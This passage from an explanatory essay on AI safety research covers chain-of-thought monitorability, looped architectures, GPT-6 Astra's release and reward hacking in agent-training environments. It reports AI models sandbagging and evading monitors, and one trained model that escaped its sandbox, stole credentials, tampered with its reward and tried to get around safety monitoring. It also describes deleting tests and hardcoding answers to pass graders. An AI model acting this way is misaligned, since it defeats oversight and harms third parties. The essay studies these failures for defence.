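Christiano disagreed, arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would have adopted it eventually. He also thought researchers had to build the basic method before they could study its deeper failures, such as models that learn to mislead their judges. In his view, holding it back would have made people underestimate what AI could do, and progress might have come more suddenly. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI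 forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged this in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF and had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and many people had not realised how good language models already were.

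The two were closer than this suggests. Habryka assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano found this plausible and estimated that it would bring general AI forward by a week or two at most. He put the full effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards general AI than most investment did, and guessed that it should count three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense, which an estimate in weeks would not capture.

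The evidence about RLHF itself was weak. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that suggested a modest improvement, but OpenAI might also have changed the data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. He believed it was commercially unviable because Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about the training.

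InstructGPT's results give Habryka's side some support. The training probably made the model a much better product, since people preferred it to one more than a hundred times its size. Imitation alone might have achieved part of that gain, so the results don't show how much RLHF added.

Another commenter argued that if developers would have used RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a good answer, but if safety researchers brought the method forward by a year, they also brought forward any harm from its commercial effects, so the value of that year depends on how much they learned in it.

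Christiano's low estimate relied partly on safety researchers being a small fraction of the people advancing AI. They may be a larger fraction in a new paradigm with only a handful of groups, where one researcher who makes the method work could noticeably speed up its development.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

If a method's effects on safety and usefulness are hard to separate, they may also be hard to measure separately. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

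The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used a standard statistical method to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −100 per cent means the reverse order. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 in safety, the correlation is 80 per cent.

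On average, the tests of general ability had a correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety benchmark above that level is no more distinct from capability than another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 per cent as low. In their results, a higher score on every benchmark means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
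|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, a task used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversational answers that a language model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users vote for | 62.1% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated text that tries to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
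| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena come closest to measuring what preference training aims at, and more capable models did better on both. This supports the critics' view that satisfying people's preferences overlaps heavily with being useful. But the study compared different models, while a safety method changes a particular model, so the result doesn't show that preference training has no safety value. The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety.

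The negative correlations are more useful for choosing research. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous weapons, so developers can't expect those problems to disappear as models improve. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse, rather than those that greater capability will probably fix.

The choice of formula can also determine whether a calibration benchmark measures something separate from accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always states 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always states 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated,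 but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the first model is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a formula that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, before today's reasoning models, so the exact figures may no longer hold. Ren and colleagues suspected that two older robustness tests had once measured something distinct from capability but stopped doing so as models improved.

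An early entrant can't repeat this study in a new paradigm with only two or three working models. But she can train the same system at several sizes, without any safety method, and check whether its score on her safety measure improves with size. If it does, developers will probably raise the score just by building larger systems, and she should look for a different problem or a better measure.

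## New architectures and the effort to keep reasoning readable

The effort to keep chains of thought readable is the fullest recent case of researchers trying to protect a default that helps safety before a new architecture replaces it. Reasoning models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language because of how transformers work, and nobody designed them that way for safety. In July 2025, researchers from competing laboratories asked developers not to lose this property by accident. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Press reports at the time said the company had changed the architecture.

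### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer's later layers can pass results back to its earlier ones only through the tokens it writes, so the number of layers limits how far it can reason without writing. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformer has 60 layers and each layer counts as one step. However much text the model has read, it can take at most 60 steps in a row without writing a token. A problem that needs 600 steps, each depending on the one before, takes ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least nine tokens along the way. In practice it would need far more, because one token holds very little information.

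Korbak and colleagues conclude that for hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. This doesn't guarantee that people can read it. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a strong tendency to use words in their usual senses, but the model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

Korbak and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might reveal a plan to misbehave. It may need to write the plan down to carry it out, or it may simply tend to think out loud on tasks it could do silently. Training can remove a tendency fairly easily, so monitoring that relies on it is less secure. They think many of the worst harms, such as sabotage that takes planning, would require written reasoning, but treat this as an open question. A harmful action that takes little thought may not show up in the text at all.

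### What researchers asked developers to do

The July 2025 paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and independent safety groups, all writing in a personal capacity. They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed publicly about Astra a year later.

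Korbak and colleagues described several ways to lose monitorability besides the drift away from readable language. A developer might grade the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite. Grading only the final answers could have a similar effect, since the same weights produce both the answers and the reasoning. A new architecture might let the model do long reasoning inside its layers without needing to write it down.

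"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents released with a new model), and use them when deciding what to train and release. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might decide against it, or go ahead and explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might return to an earlier saved version of the model.

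The paper stopped short of asking for a ban. Some researchers want to train models on the quality of their reasoning steps, a method called process supervision. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that this could make models much safer, and a firm commitment to leave the chain of thought alone would rule it out. They wrote that a developer could reasonably accept, for example, a technique that greatly improved a model's behaviour but slightly reduced monitorability.

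In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, recommended much of this as industry norms. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to look nice and to prefer architectures that need them for serial reasoning. The preference for such architectures would end once researchers could learn as much by examining a model's internal calculations. The Forum also declined to recommend showing chains of thought to the public, because companies might then feel pressure to tidy them up.

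A laboratory can keep its graders from reading the chain of thought without waiting for its rivals, although it gives up whatever process supervision might have achieved. Refusing a more efficient architecture is harder, because it could put the laboratory at a disadvantage in every product it sells. The Forum acknowledged that other considerations might override its advice. As an example of a worthwhile sacrifice, it suggested only that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability to avoid making the reasoning much less legible.

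### Measuring monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, which it describes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the answer changed. In others, experts list the possible routes to a solution and the monitor has to identify which one the model took. The rest test whether a monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

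In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², multiplies the rate at which the monitor flags cases with the behaviour by the rate at which it clears cases without it. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Over two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, but OpenAI cautioned that larger runs could still reduce it. Monitors did poorly on one test of detecting reasoning about pleasing the user.

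OpenAI also trained a family of models in which the largest used over a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. A bigger model does more calculation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen inside the layers. At similar capability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the small model means using more computation and perhaps accepting slightly worse results, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them was well off the trend, but it suggests that simply enlarging an ordinary transformer can move reasoning out of the text.

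In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) promised to include results in future system cards for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remained an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI also added results to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

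OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile found a fault in one of their own results, an apparent fall in monitorability during a large training run. The result came from a test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the score was counting ordinary mistakes that looked like an effect of the test. The correction uses some of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the others to calculate the score. If a model gives 3 wrong answers out of 18 without a hint and 5 out of 18 with one, the difference is 11 percentage points, but it would have to exceed about 27 to count. With the correction, too few problems qualified in the later part of the run for OpenAI to report a score.

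As models misbehave less often in tests, the tests contain fewer examples for judging the monitor. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to make a model's release depend on a monitorability score.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces a measure that takes fewer resources. A language model rates each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether the user could follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The measure uses only hard problems that the tested model got right, because reasoning on easy problems may be an explanation added afterwards, and reasoning in failed attempts may be confused for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

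Emmons and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and all scored above 95 per cent of the maximum on both measures. When the researchers removed steps or scrambled the language, the relevant score fell, as it should. The method gives early warning that less of a model's reasoning is appearing in the text, but they point out that it can't show whether a model that wanted to hide something would succeed.

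### Accidental breaches of the training norm

Developers try to keep graders from reading the chain of thought. If a grader lowers the score whenever a model admits to cheating there, the model may learn to stop admitting it and go on cheating.

Because of a technical error, Anthropic exposed chains of thought to its graders in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a review by the safety group Redwood Research, lists two other incidents. In the first, a separate error exposed chains of thought in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The second involved the older Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should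 avoid the practice.

Redwood Research thought the large error should have been easy to find by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent of the episodes were faulty, a sample of that size would miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. It would catch an error affecting 0.01 per cent of episodes only about 1 per cent of the time, so finding the smaller error would have required an automatic test. One option is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research guessed that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

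It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the review, guessed that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he didn't think the accidents were the main reason. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, so training that improves the answers can also change how they think. According to the review, Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk report, which may explain why preventing the error had not been a priority.

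Redwood Research praised OpenAI in the same review for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect the mistake, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made it too. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which are complete records of the model's attempts at a task.

When OpenAI checked for damage, it found no measurable difference between the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. It also repeated the training of a smaller relative, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

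OpenAI shared a draft of its findings before publication, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with them. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the error would otherwise have caused, but still worried about rare statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected trajectories and the grader penalised it each time, that would be 15 trajectories in every million overall, too few to change the average scores but possibly enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. The reviewer estimated about a 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

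The review gives the share of affected trajectories in this example as 0.015 per cent, ten times too high. The error weakens the argument that even a tiny share of such a large training run could exceed the amounts used in published experiments. The argument could still be right, but readers can't check it because OpenAI keeps the size of the run secret.

Redwood Research advised outsiders not to focus too much on these accidents. A habit of leaving things out could also pass from one model to the next through training data, even if no grader reads the chain of thought, so a laboratory could follow the norm perfectly and still lose monitorability.

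### How recurrent depth works

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends each token through some or all of its layers more than once before writing the next one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026. The data passes through the model's 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 steps. An ordinary transformer would need 44 separate layers for the same number of steps.

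Looping saves memory because the second pass uses the same weights as the first. The model still does 44 layers' worth of arithmetic, so looping doesn't save computation, but it lets a model of a given size do more reasoning on each token.

The number of serial steps per token is the number of layers in the loop times the number of times the loop runs, plus any layers outside the loop. Raschka describes the layouts below. Huginn is a research model trained with varying numbers of loops, so a user can choose the number when running it.

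| Model | Layers outside the loop | Layers in the loop | Loops | Steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 4 | 4 | 64 | 260 |

Raising a loop count can be much easier than adding layers. New layers add weights that have to be trained, and a deeper model makes all of pretraining slower and more expensive. A developer can train a looped model with few loops and raise the number afterwards, perhaps with a little extra training. The forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that Huginn rarely used 64 loops in training but could use them effectively afterwards.

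But more loops don't always help. Huginn's score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight, while its results in mathematics and programming kept improving. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought little benefit, slowed training and made it less stable. According to a literature summary in the essay, written by the AI model Claude Fable, Loopie, the largest looped model published by July 2026, has 20 billion weights and uses only two loops. The summary also cites a study in which performance became unpredictable once a model ran more loops than it had trained with. So the published models give little sign that loop counts rise with size, although all of them are far smaller than leading commercial models.

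Even two loops may make training cheaper. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary transformers with about the same number of weights and the same computation per token. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. The largest models had 54 billion weights, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training computation to predict text with the same accuracy. On a hypothetical $1 billion training run, a developer that refused to use loops would give up savings of roughly $70 million to $180 million.

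Other designs could reduce the need for text much more. The *Full-bandwidth transformer*, which Raschka also describes, combines each new token with the last layer's unwritten result from the previous token and feeds the combination into the first layer. An ordinary transformer can't send unwritten results back this way. In the hypothetical 60-layer model from earlier, looping three times would raise the longest unwritten chain of reasoning from 60 steps to 180. Passing unwritten results from token to token would raise it to 30,000 steps over 500 tokens, and the chain would keep growing as the model wrote more.

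In one experiment with this design, a model with a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The difference disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The researchers did not test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026) repeated this as fact in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. But OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), an audit of what the leading developers publish.

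Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that The Information's report was confused and that he didn't want it to start a race towards models nobody can monitor. He wrote that OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, had a computational depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that monitorability was fragile and getting worse for reasons other than changes in architecture, and that OpenAI was working to strengthen it.

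His statement limits how deep the model is but doesn't establish how OpenAI built it. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented figure), Astra could have 200 ordinary layers, 100 that it runs twice, or 50 that it runs four times. Raschka thought some form of looping was highly likely but noted that the statement also fit an ordinary transformer. According to the forum essay, there is no reason to expect a looped model to be harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth.

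The critics mostly worried about what would come next. Kahn found that several experts feared OpenAI would normalize the technique and other companies would take it further, whatever its effect on Astra. Greenblatt called the statement on depth useful but pointed out that the loop count might be an adjustable setting that OpenAI had kept low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a greater depth, whether the model could already do an unusual amount without writing anything out, and whether the design made it natural to increase depth in later models.

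Irving questioned whether a limit of this size offered much protection. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what a calculation can do in a given number of steps, and they agreed that a limit on depth has to be very low to restrict a system much. The forum essay mentions an experimental result that supports his doubt, suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can handle tasks twice as long, measured by the time a person would need, without writing any reasoning. If that held, doubling the layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold. The essay says that the experiments had several confounding factors and that loops would probably add less than separate layers.

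OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

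The system card calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitors with access to the full record did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of output. Astra was also much better at shaping its chain of thought on request, scoring 60.9 per cent against Sol's 16.1 per cent, according to the news site Forkast. A model would need this kind of control over its reasoning to hide a plan deliberately, though it won't necessarily use that control to deceive anyone.

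OpenAI gave two main reasons for considering the release still acceptable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. However, the monitor depends partly on the chain of thought, so it may have become less reliable just as OpenAI began to use it more widely. If the flagging in the simulation also relied on the chain of thought, the lower number of flags is weaker evidence too. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

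### Separating architecture from other causes

The public evidence can't support Forkast's claim that recurrent depth explains Astra's less legible reasoning. Astra also differs from Sol in training data, training methods, general ability and probably size. Any of these could affect monitorability, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that changes only the architecture.

Raschka favoured the simpler explanation that more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so their reasoning is shorter and gives a monitor less to read. In the previous generation, the small GPT-5.6 Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach a similar result, and he didn't think anyone considered Sol much harder to interpret because it wrote less. Length probably explains part of Astra's decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Astra also did worse than Sol when the two produced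 similar amounts of output.

Other developers' models give some support to Pachocki's view that architecture isn't the main cause. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. No developer has confirmed using latent reasoning, which a model carries out internally without text, in a leading model. If none does, something else must be weakening monitorability across the industry. This inference is uncertain because Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish full details of their architectures either.

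Greater capability does not have to bring as sharp a change as OpenAI reported for Astra. Anthropic's recent system cards still report cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from its actual reasoning, but fewer in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind found that, after adjusting for length, Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than an earlier Gemini model.

A direct test would be to train two models, one looped and one ordinary, on the same data with the same computation, and then compare their monitorability at equal ability. *SMELT* shows how to match the computation. A test needing less computation would be to run a single model that allows different numbers of loops, such as Huginn, and measure the coverage of its reasoning at 8, 32 and 64 loops. If coverage fell as loops were added, the loops would be a likely cause, because the weights would be the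 same each time. The researcher would need problems that a small model could solve only by writing out its reasoning, because coverage on easier problems would be weak evidence.

### What the norm changed

The clearest change has been in measurement and reporting. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 against five indicators:

- outside access to the raw chain of thought, together with details of the architecture
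- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects the calculation that produced the answer
- how often monitors catch harmful behaviour
- how much reading the chain of thought helps them

All three developers received full marks for the last indicator and partial marks for the other four.

Developers typically received partial marks for using only one method, publishing the result outside the system card, or providing summaries instead of the full text. Even where companies received full marks, they used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared directly. In March 2026, OpenAI first reported how much the chain of thought helps monitors, in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it has continued to do so. Google DeepMind now reports legibility in much the way Emmons and colleagues proposed.

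This was not due to the norm alone. OpenAI had published research on monitoring chains of thought in March 2025, four months before the multi-laboratory paper, and some of the people who developed its evaluations also co-wrote that paper. The paper and the Forum's brief probably did more to spread an existing practice than to create one. Still, without published evaluations, outsiders might never have learned that Astra was harder to monitor.

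The norm against grading chains of thought gave staff a rule to check their training against, and they found that they had broken it. OpenAI built its detection system because it wanted to avoid such grading. Anthropic's repeated errors suggest the rule had less influence there, at least until 2026.

There is little evidence on whether the effort to keep reasoning readable has affected model design. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. If so, concern for monitorability affected the architecture of a leading model, which most safety research does not do. Outsiders can't check this or find out how much capability OpenAI gave up.

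There is no sign that the norm prevented or delayed a release. OpenAI measured a substantial decline, published it, faced criticism from researchers and a US senator, and kept the model on sale. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. But neither the 2025 paper nor the Forum's brief sets one. Both let a developer weigh monitorability against other benefits, and OpenAI could argue that it had done so. This wording made the norm acceptable to competing companies, but it also meant that nobody could show that one of them had broken it.

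A strict rule against any decline in monitorability would also have had drawbacks. In 2025 nobody could say how much monitorability was enough, and at least one apparent decline in OpenAI's early results turned out to be noise, so the rule might have stopped a release because of a statistical error. It might also have blocked process supervision before anyone knew whether it worked. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, which favours the looser version, so long as developers tighten it as the evidence improves.

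### What is still open

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for unwritten reasoning. Fabien Roger earlier proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through readable words. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 serial operations per token, so a model of its depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Irving thinks limits of this kind are far too loose. A suitable limit would have to come from experiments on what models can do at each depth, and the results will change as training improves.

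Greenblatt and two colleagues want developers to report a model's "opaque serial depth", the longest calculation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step, and to have outsiders verify the figure. They also want each developer to publish a policy on which architectures could reduce monitorability and what evidence would rule that out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind would go further and require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to demonstrate that monitorability has not declined. Davies and Bearman, who describe both proposals, think their own indicators would complement them.

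One advantage of reporting depth is that an engineer can calculate it from the model's design without running any tests. But two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much they write. A single figure could also leave out that the developer can raise the loop count later, so a report would have to give both the depth in current use and the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

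Disclosure to outsiders remains limited. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural details that were highly relevant to a risk assessment with outside evaluators, but it worries about leaks. Pachocki promised to publish more about why monitorability is declining, and according to Kahn, he also promised more details about Astra's architecture.

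A researcher who wants to influence this choice has to reach developers before they pretrain their next model. Nanbeige's developers got better results by training a looped model from the beginning than by converting a finished model into a looped one, and a company that has spent months on pretraining is unlikely to start again because of a poor monitorability score. The researcher could start now with a small looped model such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose weights are public, which would let others repeat her experiments.

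## Agent-training environments

Developers can replace a faulty training environment between runs or even during one, whereas a new architecture requires a new round of pretraining. Companies already rely heavily on environments to build agents, so the field is unlikely to abandon them. The main difficulty for alignment researchers is that companies keep the most important environments private.

### One coding task from start to finish

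Prime Intellect, which runs the environment hub mentioned earlier, uses the word "harness" for the program that lets a model use an environment's tools. A harness usually runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach. *Environment Hub* lists Claude Code and Codex, which programmers use for everyday work, as examples.

Suppose a calendar program skips 29 February in leap years. Training on this invented task would go roughly as follows:

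1. The training software starts a fresh sandbox containing the program and its tests, and instructs the model to fix the bug so that the tests pass.
2. The model asks to see the files. The harness runs the command and returns the result. The model then runs the tests, sees two of them fail, edits the code and tries again until it declares the job finished or runs out of time.
3. The harness saves a trace, which is a record of every message, command and result.
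4. The grader runs the tests and gives the attempt 1 point if they all pass and 0 if they don't.
5. The software repeats the task, say 16 times, and compares the scores. If four attempts pass, the average is 0.25. In one common method, each passing attempt then counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make everything the model did in the passing attempts more likely and everything it did in the failing ones less likely.

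The algorithm receives only the scores. If one of the four passing attempts deleted the failing tests, it earns the same +0.75 as a real repair. A model could also write code that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. Protecting the test files would stop the first trick and better tests would stop the second, but somebody has to think of both before training starts.

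### How a faulty grader spreads cheating

A simple calculation shows how quickly an exploit can take over. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard task succeed 20 per cent of the time, that an exploit always passes the grader, and that 1 per cent of attempts use it. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the share of attempts that take each approach by its average reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 per cent. If p is the exploit's current share, its next share is

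p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

The ratio of exploits to honest attempts therefore grows fivefold with each update:

| Updates | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass the grader | Attempts that really fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

As the pass rate climbs from 21 to 89 per cent, the model almost stops fixing bugs. A developer who watched only the pass rate might conclude that training was going very well.

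Hard tasks are the most vulnerable. If the task were easier and honest attempts succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the exploit would need 21 updates, instead of three, to account for more than half of all attempts. If the task were broken, so that honest attempts never succeeded, the exploit would account for every attempt after one update. Making the exploit rarer at the start doesn't help much, because one that began in one attempt in a million would still need only nine updates to account for more than half.

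A partial fix may not be enough either. If the grader caught the exploit half the time, the exploit's share would still reach 28 per cent after four updates. The share would stop growing only if the grader caught the exploit at least 80 per cent of the time, because cheating would then earn no more reward on average than honest work. On a task where honest attempts succeed 5 per cent of the time, the grader would have to catch the exploit 95 per cent of the time.

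Real training is slower and less predictable. Training algorithms limit how far one update can move the model, honest attempts improve with practice, and the model may never find the exploit. Still, a grader needs to be most accurate on the hardest tasks, where mistakes are probably also hardest for people to notice.

### An experiment with 80 faulty environments

If models cheated only on the tasks where they learned to, reward hacking would mainly be a product-quality problem. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating spreads beyond those tasks by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models had exploited some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found the rest exploitable.

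The model learned to cheat in training and then behaved badly in situations largely unrelated to the training tasks. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations before this training. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Its chain of thought was strongly focused on getting a high score.

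The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task in hand. This is only partly reassuring, because it means ordinary alignment tests could easily miss the misbehaviour.

Anthropic ran the same simulations on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Those models had also gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, so the faulty environments explain the misbehavior better than the amount of training does. But every environment in the experiment was exploitable, so the experiment is good evidence about a badly neglected training run and weaker evidence about one where only a minority of environments are faulty. In the simulations, another language model generated the results of every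 tool the model used, so none of the attacks took place on a real network.

Some models that companies have released show signs of similar motives. Redwood Research's *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because it raises their score. In a comment on the forum essay *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a researcher said that recent Anthropic models, such as Mythos Preview, had become more inclined to exploit their awareness of graders as training went on, although a forum comment is weak evidence.

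### Remedies and their limits

Developers can look for faulty environments and repair them before training. One of the experiment's researchers expects this to get harder as models get smarter, and recommends combining it with methods that limit the damage from undetected exploits.

One such method is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduce in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, the developer instructs the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. In a coding task, for example, the instructions might ask for a solution that merely passes the tests. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat when asked, rather than as a general habit, and so cheat less once the instruction is removed. This does not fix the environment, and the model still spends its training practising an exploit instead of learning to program.

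Developers can also add environments that reward good behaviour, which Anthropic found could substantially reduce reward hacking. These environments probably need to include tools. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its alignment data was ordinary chats. Anthropic later ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, and *Teaching Claude why* reports that the model's rate of misbehaviour as an agent fell only slightly and levelled off early.

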